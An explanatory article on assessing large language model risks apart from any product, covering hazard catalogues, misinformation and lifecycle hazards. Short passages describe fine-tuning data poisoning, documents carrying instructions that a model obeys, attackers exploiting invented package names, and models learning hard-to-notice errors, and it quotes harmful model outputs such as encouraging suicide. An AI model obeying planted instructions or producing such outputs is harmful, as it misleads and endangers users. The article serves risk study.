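# System-agnostic risk assessment of large language models

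## What it means to assess a language model apart from any system

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can produce text of its own. A system-agnostic risk assessment is an attempt to work out what harm such a model could do before anyone has decided which product will contain it, who will use that product, or where. Companies, academics and government bodies publish these assessments, which cover dangers such as leaked personal data, help with fraud, biased language and false information. Whether a false sentence hurts anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next, and an assessor can't know these things without a product in view.

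### The model and the system around it

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks one, either the most likely or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) uses the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", to which the likely continuation is "Neil Armstrong". A prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed produces "the Shire" in the same way, even though his return happens only in a novel. Later training can make true continuations more likely, but the prediction step does not include a check against the world.

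Fine-tuning matters for deciding what counts as the same model. Developers usually train a model on raw text first, then fine-tune it on example answers and people's ratings of its output. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning alters the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that hold the model's knowledge. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model can therefore behave differently, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

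Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a language model does nothing until someone builds software around it. Even a bare chatbot needs one loop that keeps drawing words from the model and another that alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Commercial products add standing instructions from the operator (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, stored records of past conversations, and often retrieval, which fetches documents or web pages and places them in the model's input before it answers. A system consists of the model, everything built around it, and the people who run and use it.

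What a system adds to a model can change how often its answers are true. On FreshQA, a test that includes questions about recent events, retrieval improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0 percent, according to figures Lin cites. Lin recommends specifying the tools and settings behind any claim about capability or risk.

People use "language model" for both the network and the product, which blurs the boundary between model and system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the existing definitions inconsistent. Under their own proposal, which is fairly easy to apply, the model includes the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them, but not the system prompt or the retrieval database. Filters are harder to classify because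 some of them also contain trained parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same boundary with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

Suppose a developer licenses the same model to two customers. One runs a public chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The other sells hospitals a tool that summarises a patient's notes for the doctor on the next shift. The chatbot receives a short question and has to answer largely from what the model's weights encode, unless its operator has added web search. The summariser receives pages of notes, and everything it writes should come from them.

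### Three objects of assessment

An assessor can examine language models as a class, a specific model, or a specific system in use. System-agnostic assessment covers the first two.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known assessment of language models as a class. It describes 21 risks in six areas and sets aside risks that depend on specific applications. That exclusion proved hard to keep to, since one of the six areas concerns conversational agents, which are a particular use of a language model.

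*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, a model that writes computer code. The analysts measured what the model could do before they assessed its risks, because a conventional risk assessment assumes some knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails, and nobody has that knowledge yet for a new model. They also treated Codex as a component of possible systems, so their analysis still included some assumptions about how it might be used.

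Assessing a system in use means examining the finished product. *Auditing large language models* (2023) separates audits of the model from audits of the application and adds a governance audit, which examines processes instead of performance. It proposes that auditors coordinate all three, since none gives enough assurance alone.

It is easy to confuse a test of a language model with a test of a system built on it. Many published tests of "a model" are, strictly, tests of whatever system the company let the testers use. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Lin describes how its official app runs filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive subjects, while further refusals come from the weights themselves. A tester who uses the app sees the combined effect, while one who downloads the weights sees only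 the behaviour that came from training. Other groups have since retrained or edited the weights to remove much of that behaviour. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders often cannot tell which behaviour comes from the model and which from a filter.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers had agreed on terms for discussing risk long before language models. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

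*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for documenting risks in a given use. It applies these terms to language models by treating the model's behaviours as hazards. In the paper's example, the same hazard, false or misleading output, may pose a high risk when a user wants political information and a low risk when the user is writing fiction.

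The engineering terms need two adjustments to fit language models. First, harm from here on includes damage to institutions and public life, as it usually does for people who study language models. An example is the loss of trust in shared information that Weidinger and colleagues describe. Second, the terms must account for the indirect way false information causes harm. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, gives incorrect information as an example of a hazard. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide for device makers, reports that this confuses readers, because incorrect information cannot injure anyone directly. Somebody has to read the false statement, believe it and act on it, or fail to act, before there is any harm.

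The chatbot and the summariser differ in the chain of events leading to harm. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. The chatbot has enormous exposure, though most of its questions are trivial, and its users have no particular duty to check the answers. The summariser has few readers, all professionals who have the original notes available, but a mistake can reach a patient the same night. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates a public chatbot without tools as a medium risk because exposure is large and side effects are limited, and warns of "high consequences for hallucinated or incomplete advice" in healthcare.

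The procedure in ISO/IEC's guide starts with the likely users, then covers the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards and an estimate of the risk. Someone who assesses a model apart from any system lacks the information for the first steps and has to start at the hazards. They can report what the model tends to do, how often it does so under test, and how bad the results could be in an imagined setting, but they cannot estimate exposure or the chance of catching an error. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the whole evaluation becomes intractable without stated conditions of use.

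### Development, deployment and integration

Catalogues of hazards are often organized by the stages of a model's life. Development covers building and training the model. Deployment makes it available for use through a chat page, an interface that other companies' software can connect to, or a downloadable file. Integration builds it into other software, workflows and institutions. In the hospital example, integration includes both connecting the model to the records software and deciding to make the summary part of the handover between shifts.

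Other writers classify hazards differently. Bengio and colleagues divide the process into six stages and put system integration before deployment, because they have in mind a company that assembles a finished product and then launches it. When a hospital supplier licenses a model that is already on the market, integration comes after deployment. Weidinger and colleagues concentrate on the operation of models and mostly leave out the harms of training them, such as the working conditions of the people who label data. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks by the part of the system concerned (the input, the model, the toolchain for development and deployment, or the output) instead of by stage. A false web page that reaches a model through retrieval could count as an integration hazard in one scheme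 and an input risk in this one. A tally of hazards per stage therefore means little when it draws on catalogues with different stages.

### Originated and relayed falsehoods

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent, and is usually called disinformation when it is meant to deceive. A language model's false statements are commonly called "hallucinations", which Bengio and colleagues define as inaccurate or misleading information that a model or system generates and presents as fact. That definition does not cover the origin of the falsehood, which matters a great deal to an assessor.

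An originated falsehood is a false statement that the model makes without having received it in its input. A relayed falsehood is one that the model receives in a prompt, document or search result and repeats as true. The two products provide examples of both kinds.

| | Public chatbot | Hospital-notes summariser |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A short question, sometimes with web pages | Pages of one patient's notes |
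| Originated falsehood | It invents a side effect for a drug | It adds a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the notes |
| Relayed falsehood | It repeats a false claim from the user's question or from a web page | It repeats an allergy that a nurse entered for the wrong patient |
| What a check can catch | Either error, if the user consults a reliable source | The invented diagnosis, if the doctor rereads the notes; the allergy only if someone asks the patient |

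The last row shows the practical reason for keeping the two apart. Comparing the summary with its source reveals what the model made up, but it can make an error already in the source look correct. One can argue that a summariser that reproduces the wrong allergy has worked correctly and that the fault lies with the record, but the patient is in the same danger whether the error came from the model or the record.

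The distinction between originated and relayed falsehoods corresponds roughly to where a system holds information. Lin separates what the weights encode, what is in the current input, and what the product stores outside the model and inserts when needed. Originated falsehoods come from the weights or from a faulty reading of a correct input. Relayed falsehoods come from the input, including anything the product has inserted into it. In a long conversation, an answer the model made up becomes part of the input for the next reply, but the falsehood still counts as originated if it first appeared in the model's output.

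A falsehood absorbed from training data is harder to classify. Suppose thousands of web pages repeat a myth about a drug, the developer trains the model on them, and the chatbot then tells the myth to a user who asked a neutral question. The definition above counts this falsehood as originated, because nothing in the input was false. But people wrote it first, and in an ordinary sense the model passed it on. There is still good reason to classify it as originated. Sun and colleagues treat training data as part of the model's scope and retrieved data as part of the system's, and this division matches who can act on each, since the hospital can correct its records but cannot clean the developer's training data.

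A drawback of this choice is that it groups a widely believed myth with a court case the model has invented, although better training data might correct the myth but do little to prevent the invention. Outsiders can seldom tell the two kinds of error apart, because developers disclose little about their training data and the weights hold only a lossy compression of it, with no record of which page the model learned something from.

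### Why anyone assesses the technology first

Although risk depends heavily on the system, the main argument for assessing a model before it is built into one is that a single model can end up inside thousands of products, most of which its developer cannot see. The company that licensed the model to the hospital supplier may know that requests are coming from a medical customer, but not how tired the doctors are or whether they reread the notes. A firm that publishes its weights for download knows even less. As Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall such a model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring. The developer of such a model can build an assessment's findings into every copy only if the assessment takes place before release.

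Some faults are also easiest to fix at their source. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that leaks private details because they were in its training data. The developer can remove such details before training, whereas each company that builds a product on the model could only try to filter them out afterwards. Many of these companies are small, and a shared list of hazards gives them a starting point. This is partly why there are official documents such as the Generative AI Profile, which Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The profile is voluntary, and because it applies across sectors, a hospital supplier and the operator of a public chatbot can use the same text.

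## How experts draw up catalogues of hazards

Most system-agnostic assessments of language models start from a hazard catalogue, a structured list that usually gives a mechanism and an example for each hazard. Experts mostly don't run their own tests to write one, but collect hazards others have reported, add those they expect, and sort them. The most cited catalogue is the 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues, which had 1,106 Google Scholar citations by November 2025, more than any other document reviewed in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

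### From workshops to a list

The 23 researchers who wrote the 2021 report also wrote a shorter conference paper, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), which explains their procedure. They began with horizon-scanning workshops, where DeepMind researchers from different disciplines tried to name risks that had already appeared or might appear later. They then reviewed the literature to understand each risk better and to look for gaps. Their reading included technical tests of model safety, gender studies, philosophy, political science, policy papers, reports by civil-society groups and news articles. Finally, they looked for common themes and sorted the risks into areas.

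Each entry in the 2021 report opens with a short, usually invented exchange in which a model shows the behaviour in question. The entry then describes the harm, gives published examples and adds further considerations. The authors wrote that responsible innovation also requires dialogue with affected communities. But the workshops took place among the company's own researchers, so the report could easily miss a risk that none of them had encountered or read about.

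The 2021 report arranges its 21 risks as follows.

| Area | Mechanism | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reflects unjust or toxic tendencies in its training text | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some social groups |
| Information hazards | The model produces private or safety-critical information that its training data contain or imply | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
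| Misinformation harms | The model assigns high probability to false, misleading or poor-quality information | Spreading false or misleading information; causing material harm that way, for example in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts |
| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and impersonation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
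| Human-computer interaction harms | The model talks with a user | Overreliance on a system that seems human; exploiting trust to obtain private information; stereotypes conveyed by an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental costs of operation; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access |

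Sorting risks by mechanism helps whoever has to fix them. A model can reveal a person's secret because it memorised the secret from its training data or because it correctly inferred it from patterns in data about other people. These two privacy risks look identical to the person affected, but removing that person's details from the training data would prevent only the first.

The six mechanisms, however, differ in kind. Three concern what the model has learned, one concerns a person's intentions, one the conversational format, and one the wider economy. As a result, a single false sentence about a drug can fall under several of them. It is a misinformation harm if the model made it up, a malicious use if someone asked for it to deceive others, and an interaction harm if the reader believed it because the chatbot seemed human.

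### What "observed" means

Weidinger and colleagues label each risk "observed" if it is a well-documented problem that needs mitigation, or "anticipated" if its likelihood needs further analysis. They label all three misinformation risks "observed" and all four malicious uses "anticipated".

Readers can easily infer too much from the labels. The main example of material harm from false information is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. When medical practitioners asked it whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, it answered "I think you should". Nobody came to harm, since the patient did not exist, so in the terms used here the practitioners observed a hazard and only predicted the harm.

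The labels also depend on judgement. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues labelled disinformation "anticipated", and a year later they changed the label to "observed". They supported the change with two pieces of evidence that their 2021 report had already cited: a study in which people could not tell machine-written fake news from the human-written kind, and a student's GPT-3 blog post that had fooled many readers.

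The authors deliberately left out the harms of training, the risks of specific applications, capabilities they thought were several years off, models that combine text with images or robotics, and the benefits of language models. Excluding specific applications is hard to reconcile with the misinformation entry, where the worst cases come from medicine and law. A model that states the wrong dose of a drug endangers someone only if people use it for medical advice, so the authors had to imagine an application to describe the harm.

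### The misinformation entry

Weidinger and colleagues count a statement as true if it matches the facts in the world. They expect even powerful models to state falsehoods, because a likely sentence can be false.

Their first misinformation risk is the spread of false or misleading information in general. In their invented example, a user asks how traffic rules differ between the UK and India, and the model wrongly answers that people in the UK drive on the right. An individual may come to hold a false belief, which the authors regard as a threat to personal autonomy, or grow more confident in an unfounded opinion. For society, they fear distrust, polarisation and damage to democratic decisions. They add a special case in which a model presents a majority opinion as fact and so pushes minority views aside.

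The published evidence for this risk concerns the model's output. GPT-3 tended to give common answers where rare ones were correct, such as "America" instead of a town in Namibia. Researchers expect the same tendency to favour well-known versions of history over accurate accounts that were passed on orally, written in a less common language or censored. They also note that a model's knowledge stays fixed at the time of training unless someone updates it.

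One piece of this evidence was soon out of date. In 2021 the authors reported that larger models did worse on a test of false claims. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues wrote that larger models generally did better on factual questions, but were still unreliable on common misconceptions and on questions that need common sense or logic.

The second risk is material harm. For example, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and the model suggests a hangover, although these can be signs of an aneurysm. The paper includes harm from omissions and misleading emphasis as well as from falsehoods. It also argues that errors on ordinary subjects can be dangerous, since a driver who follows the wrong traffic rules abroad may crash. It asks how accurate a model would need to be before anyone could deploy it safely, but does not answer the question.

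The third risk is that a model leads someone to do wrong. In the example, a user asks about constant fights with their wife, and the model cites invented research in favour of "physical escalation". The evidence for this risk is the most indirect of the three. GPT-3 did little better than chance when researchers asked it to match virtues such as honesty to descriptions of actions. This shows a weak grasp of ethical terms, but it doesn't show that anyone would follow the model's advice. The 2022 paper treats this risk as part of the second.

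Nearly all of the entry concerns falsehoods that originate with the model. In each invented exchange, the model receives a short question and answers from its weights. Nothing in the entry resembles the hospital summariser that repeats an allergy from the wrong patient's record. When Weidinger and colleagues mention retrieval in 2022, they present it as a way to reduce false statements and do not consider that the retrieved document might be false.

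### Can a more accurate model be more dangerous?

One argument in the entry does not depend on how a model works. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people would come to rely heavily on the better model and its rare mistakes would have more serious consequences. They introduce the claim with "arguably" and offer no measurements of reliance.

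Simple arithmetic shows what the claim requires. Let *N* be the number of questions people ask, *e* the share of answers that are false, *r* the share of false answers that people accept and act on, and *s* the average damage when they do. The expected harm is then

*H* = *N* × *e* × *r* × *s*.

The weaker model has an error rate of 50% and the stronger one 1%, so the stronger model does more harm only if its *N* × *r* × *s* is more than 50 times that of the weaker model. The table shows the number of false answers that people act on, with damage per error held constant. All the numbers are illustrative.

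| Situation | Model right 99% of the time | Model right 50% of the time | More harm from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use; people act on 90% of the strong model's errors and 10% of the weak model's | 1,000 × 1% × 90% = 9 | 1,000 × 50% × 10% = 50 | The weak model |
| Equal use; people act on only 1% of the weak model's errors | 1,000 × 1% × 90% = 9 | 1,000 × 50% × 1% = 5 | The strong model |
| The strong model gets three times the questions | 3,000 × 1% × 90% = 27 | 1,000 × 50% × 10% = 50 | The weak model |
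| The strong model gets ten times the questions | 10,000 × 1% × 90% = 90 | 1,000 × 50% × 10% = 50 | The strong model |

If both models get equal use and each error does equal damage, a difference in reliance can rarely make the strong model more harmful. Even if people acted on every error of the strong model, they would have to act on fewer than 2% of the weak model's errors. That could happen if the weak model were so poor that everyone double-checked it. A difference in use is a more likely cause, because people ask more of a tool that works. At the reliance rates in the first row, the strong model does more harm once it gets about 5.6 times as many questions. With equal use, a 5.6-fold difference in damage per error is also enough, for example if people ask the weak model only trivia and the strong one medical questions.

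The argument is more convincing for small improvements than for the authors' own example. Suppose a hospital replaces a summariser that gets 98% of its summaries right with one that gets 99% right. Over 1,000 summaries, the number with errors falls from 20 to 10. If doctors used to miss 30% of the faulty summaries but have relaxed and now miss 70%, the number that slip through rises from 6 to 7. Because the number of errors halved, doubling the miss rate is enough to cancel the gain. Once doctors miss every error, each further gain in accuracy reduces harm unless use or severity grows.

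Total harm is also an incomplete measure. In the last row of the table, the strong model causes 90 harmful errors, but if people also act on 90% of its true answers, they use 8,910 correct ones. If they would otherwise have relied equally on a source that is wrong 5% of the time, they would have acted on 450 false answers. The argument omits this comparison, in keeping with the authors' decision not to discuss benefits.

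An assessor who has only the model can measure *e*, at least on a chosen set of questions, but the other three quantities depend on the product and its users. So the argument is a good reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of safety, but it cannot show that any particular accurate model is dangerous. In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues dropped the 99% sentence but kept the milder point that better output on some tasks may lead users to believe false output on others.

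### How later catalogues divide the same ground

Later authors split false information in different ways. The US Generative AI Profile of 2024 (NIST AI 600-1) has separate entries for "confabulation" and "information integrity". Confabulation is false content that a model states with confidence, such as a side effect invented by a chatbot. Information integrity concerns the wider supply of information, which a disinformation campaign could threaten by flooding social media with the same claim. Weidinger and colleagues instead put both individual mistakes and the loss of public trust under misinformation, and moved only deliberate campaigns to another area.

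OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten vulnerabilities for people who build applications on language models. The 2025 list replaced an earlier entry, "Overreliance", with "Misinformation", which shifts attention from the user's misplaced trust to the false output. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes overreliance as a related issue that makes the damage worse when users fail to check what they read.

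The entry is written for companies, and the first harms it lists are security breaches, damage to reputation and legal liability. In one of its scenarios, attackers find out which non-existent software packages coding assistants tend to recommend, then publish malicious packages under those names and wait for programmers to install them. This doesn't fit neatly into either misinformation or malicious use in the 2021 scheme, because the model produces the falsehood but the harm also depends on an attacker. OWASP's first recommended remedy is retrieval from trusted databases. Like the 2021 entry, this one gives little guidance on honest mistakes in trusted records.

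The AILuminate benchmark, a standard test of chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories ranging from violent crimes to privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). A working group open to anyone chose them by consensus. There is no misinformation category, but two categories touch on false statements. Defamation covers verifiably false claims that are likely to injure a living person's reputation. "Specialized advice" covers health, law, finance and elections, but graders look only for a disclaimer and are told not to judge accuracy. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose would therefore pass in this category if it added "consult a doctor".

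This is an odd way to assess medical advice, but software has to grade the answers to the benchmark's 12,000 confidential test prompts, and it can check for a disclaimer much more easily than it can check the medicine. The difficulty is a general one. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), several of whom also worked on the 2021 catalogue, note in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* that turning foresight about harms into rigorous tests is not straightforward. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their categories were "not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A good grade means that a chatbot resisted certain prompts, which is very little evidence that its answers are true.

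### A review of the catalogues

Slattery and colleagues collected the many existing classifications of AI risk, and the version they published in March 2026 covers 74 documents and 1,725 risks. In April 2024 they searched the Scopus database and seven preprint servers, then followed citations and asked experts what they had missed. This produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts, using software that used their decisions to rank the remaining records by how promising they were, so they could stop after 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Recommendations up to December 2025 added another 31.

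The review covers AI in general, and only 13 of the 74 documents are specifically about large language models. It excludes catalogues that are not in English, that cover a single sector (such as medical AI) or that cover a single type of risk (such as misinformation).

Slattery and colleagues classified each risk by when its authors expected it to occur. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it, while the remaining 25% spanned both periods or had no clear time. Their scheme has no separate stage for integration. The figures also reflect when a problem appears, which may be long after its cause. For false or misleading information, 75% of the entries fall after deployment and only 4% before, even though catalogues usually list training data among the causes.

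Misinformation appears in 47% of the documents and accounts for 5% of the risks, the lowest figures among the review's seven domains. These figures leave out some of the attention experts give to false information, because the coders assigned each risk to the single category that fitted best and put deliberate disinformation under malicious use. There it is grouped with surveillance and influence campaigns, and 51% of the documents mention that group. Coding decisions can also raise the figures for misinformation, as when the coders recorded AILuminate as covering false or misleading information although it has no category of that name.

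Slattery and colleagues started their classification from the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger's group, because it and its companion papers were among the most cited and its categories were among the most comprehensive. They sorted risks from the other documents into its six areas, revising the categories repeatedly until every relevant risk fit. The risks that most often didn't fit were failures and limitations of AI systems, security attacks, and problems of competition and governance. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and six of the domains are based on Weidinger's areas.

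### What agreement among catalogues is worth

Catalogues cover a wide range of hazards. Without a list, few people assessing a chatbot would think of stereotypes, invented software packages and the loss of oral history. Catalogues also include possible mechanisms of harm, which an assessor can test and a developer can try to interrupt.

Catalogues of hazards cannot show how often those hazards occur. The 5% figure for misinformation is a share of list entries, which depends on how finely authors divide their subject. Misinformation made up three of the 21 risks in the 2021 report but two of the 21 in the 2022 paper, because the authors had merged two entries. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database records neither the likelihood nor the severity of a risk, so a minor annoyance and a catastrophe each count as one entry.

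It is harder to judge whether the catalogues are complete, but the review gives reason to doubt it. The typical document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, the broadest covers 20, and Weidinger's 2021 report covers 13. Merging the lists improves coverage, but a merged list still omits any hazard that nobody has thought of.

The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both missed, but the estimate can be too low if one team has read the other's list. Suppose two teams each name 20 hazards and 10 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently, each found half of what the other found, which suggests that each found about half of all the hazards and that there are roughly 40 in total. If the second team had read the first team's list and the overlap were 18, the same calculation would give about 22, making both lists look nearly complete even though the number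 of real hazards had not changed.

The published catalogues are closer to the second case. Three of the 74 documents are by Weidinger and overlapping groups of co-authors. Only 21 came from the database search, while the other 53 came from citations or recommendations, which favour work that people in the field already know. Slattery and colleagues warn that starting from an existing taxonomy imposes a particular "lens", so the fact that their classification keeps Weidinger's headings is weak evidence that the headings are right. Agreement with OWASP is somewhat stronger evidence, because its contributors come from software security and worry about different victims. The catalogues agree that models produce convincing falsehoods and that people sometimes act on them, but tests and observation are needed to find out how often either happens.

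## Hazards listed for development, deployment and integration

Sorting a language model's hazards by stage helps to show who could prevent them, because each organization involved controls only some of the stages. The company that trains the model chooses the training text. A firm that builds a product on the model chooses which documents the product can read, and a hospital that buys the product decides whether staff must check the output.

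In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a long checklist for people who write safety standards for general-purpose AI. They call the entries "risk sources", essentially what other standards call hazards. They think it matters more that such a list is complete than how it is organised, and say their headings are only an aid to searching.

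Other papers organise hazards more closely around the model's lifecycle. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* divides it into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 200 papers and sorts harms into five groups: harms that precede deployment, harms in the model's direct output, misuse, effects on society, and harms in particular applications such as medicine. Most of its figures are taken from other papers with very different test conditions, so the review is more useful for identifying where hazards arise than for judging how large they are.

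The table puts each hazard at the stage where it first arises. Some placements are debatable. For example, a model's poor grasp of a rare language comes from its training text but affects nobody until speakers of that language start using the model. In the last column, the developer trains the model, the product maker builds software around it, and the operator uses that software. In the hospital example, these are the AI company, the supplier and the hospital.

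| Stage | Hazard | Mechanism | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | False, biased or private training text | The model learns from the text and may reproduce it, sometimes as misinformation | Developer |
| Development | Memorisation | The weights retain exact passages or connect facts about a person | Developer |
| Development | Tampered data | Someone plants text that changes the model's later behaviour | Developer; anyone who fine-tunes the model |
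| Development | Training that rewards confident answers | Raters approve of wrong answers that look right | Developer |
| Development | Labour and environmental costs | Training takes human labelling, electricity, water and minerals | Developer; large buyers; governments |
| Deployment | Misuse | People use the model for fraud, or for work it has no approval for | Developer; operator |
| Deployment | Uneven performance | Some languages, groups and places are rare in the training text | Developer; operator |
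| Deployment | Out-of-date knowledge | The world changes after training ends | Developer; product maker |
| Deployment | Silent updates | The developer changes the model behind the same interface | Developer; product maker |
| Deployment | Users who take the model for an expert | Fluent answers win more trust than they deserve | Product maker; operator; user |
| Integration | False or outdated documents | The model passes on their errors as true, which is also misinformation | Operator |
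| Integration | Documents that carry instructions | The model may obey text that it should only read | Product maker |
| Integration | Unchecked output | Other software acts on an error before a person sees it | Product maker |
| Integration | Excess permissions | The system can do more than its task requires | Product maker; operator |
| Integration | Dependence on one model or company | Many products share the same faults and the same point of failure | Operator; regulator |
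| Integration | Loss of staff skill | People stop practising work that the software does | Operator; educators |
| Integration | Unclear responsibility | Each party controls only part of the system | Operator; regulator |

### Development

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. Cui and colleagues report that a classifier identified about 0.2% of the documents in the training text of Llama 2, a model from Meta, as toxic, which would be two million documents in a collection of a billion. Simple filtering to remove them can make the model perform worse. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey*, strict filters can also remove minority dialects and specialised technical writing, while weak ones leave private or malicious text in place.

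People introduce some errors while preparing the data. Gipiškis and colleagues list data handling by people who don't know the subject as a hazard. For example, someone without medical training might merge two sets of patient records without noticing that they give doses in different units.

Private text in training data is a hazard partly because models memorise it. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the training text contains "Have a good day!" followed by Alice's email address, and a model given the greeting completes it with the address. Such leaks are more likely with larger models, longer prompts and passages repeated often in the training text, so developers can reduce them by removing duplicates. A model may also associate Alice's name with her address because the two often appear close together. Anyone who knows her name can then ask for the address without knowing the original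 passage. Cui and colleagues consider this kind of leak more serious.

Cui and colleagues trace privacy leaks to hostile prompts and faulty development tools as well as to the model itself. For example, ChatGPT once exposed users' chat histories because of a fault in an open-source software library, a fault that better training data would not have fixed.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* separates accidental contamination of training text, such as outdated facts, from deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants text to produce a particular behaviour later. A huge collection may dilute the planted text, but it is also too large to check fully by hand. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is more vulnerable because it uses far fewer examples, so a few bad ones can matter. Some developers collect these examples from anonymous volunteers. A volunteer could submit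 many helpful answers that all recommend the same company's drug, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time might see nothing wrong.

Training can also make a model overconfident. Developers want a model to be well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers to which it assigns a 90% probability are correct. Gipiškis and colleagues list poor calibration as a hazard because even an accurate model may give no useful warning of its mistakes. Human ratings can add to the problem, since raters who cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one may reward both equally, and the model can learn to produce errors that are hard to notice. For example, raters cannot be sure how good a quarterly business plan is until the quarter is over. The developer could employ raters who know the subject, but even experts may disagree about such a plan.

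The remaining development hazards cause harm even if nobody uses the model. Chen and colleagues describe workers who label violent and hateful text so that models can learn to refuse it, and cite reports of these workers having symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress. Developers can improve pay and working conditions, but testing the finished model won't show whether they did.

Estimates of the carbon dioxide emitted in training language models are hard to reconcile. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, repeats an estimate of about 300 tons for training GPT-4 in its report on language models in health services. Fine-tuning normally takes much less computation than training from scratch, yet Chen and colleagues cite about 500 tons just for fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters. They cite thousands of tons for the full training of the largest models. Helsedirektoratet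 notes that suppliers often disclose little about energy use and that no common standard exists for calculating it. Public buyers in Norway have some leverage, since they must give climate and the environment a weight of 30% in new purchases where relevant.

### Deployment

Once a model is available, people can use it in ways its developer did not intend. Gipiškis and colleagues list deceptive emails that a model tailors to each victim, which let a fraudster approach many people at little cost. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for such requests and close accounts, but it cannot do this for copies that people have downloaded.

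The misuse Helsedirektoratet warns of includes "unintended illegal use" by health workers. When they use an AI tool for medical purposes, Norwegian rules require them to use equipment with a CE mark, which shows conformity with European requirements. A doctor with no approved tool might paste a patient's notes into a general chatbot and ask for a diagnosis. If the chatbot's owner stores the notes and trains on them, the doctor has also created a privacy hazard for the next model. Helsedirektoratet attributes such use to impatience, ignorance or a lack of clear guidelines. A hospital can address the lack of guidelines more easily than a developer can.

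A model may also serve some users worse than others. Cui and colleagues give the example of "Where is Golmud?", a question a model may fail to answer because the name of this Chinese city is rare in its training text. The same problem affects whole languages. Chen and colleagues cite translation tests in which models invented content about three times as often in Amharic as in English. The ratio will depend on the model and the test. An average score across all users can hide such a gap. Developers can add training text in neglected languages. An operator can test the product on its own users' questions and withhold it for languages where the results are poor.

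A model's knowledge goes out of date even when the training text was accurate. If a regulator withdraws a drug a month after training ends, the model may still recommend it. The product maker can add retrieval, but the documents can also go out of date, so somebody has to remove the old drug guide from the collection.

Updating the model creates a different hazard. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, a 2023 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned companies that a model might change behind the interface they use and that their existing prompts might stop working. If the hospital supplier has written a prompt that makes the summariser put allergies first, the updated model might put them last, even though neither the supplier nor the hospital has changed anything.

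In 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* still lists unannounced version changes as an obstacle to reproducing tests. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, observe that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Developers can announce changes and keep old versions available, and product makers can repeat their tests after each update. A product that stays on an old version avoids new faults but also misses corrections.

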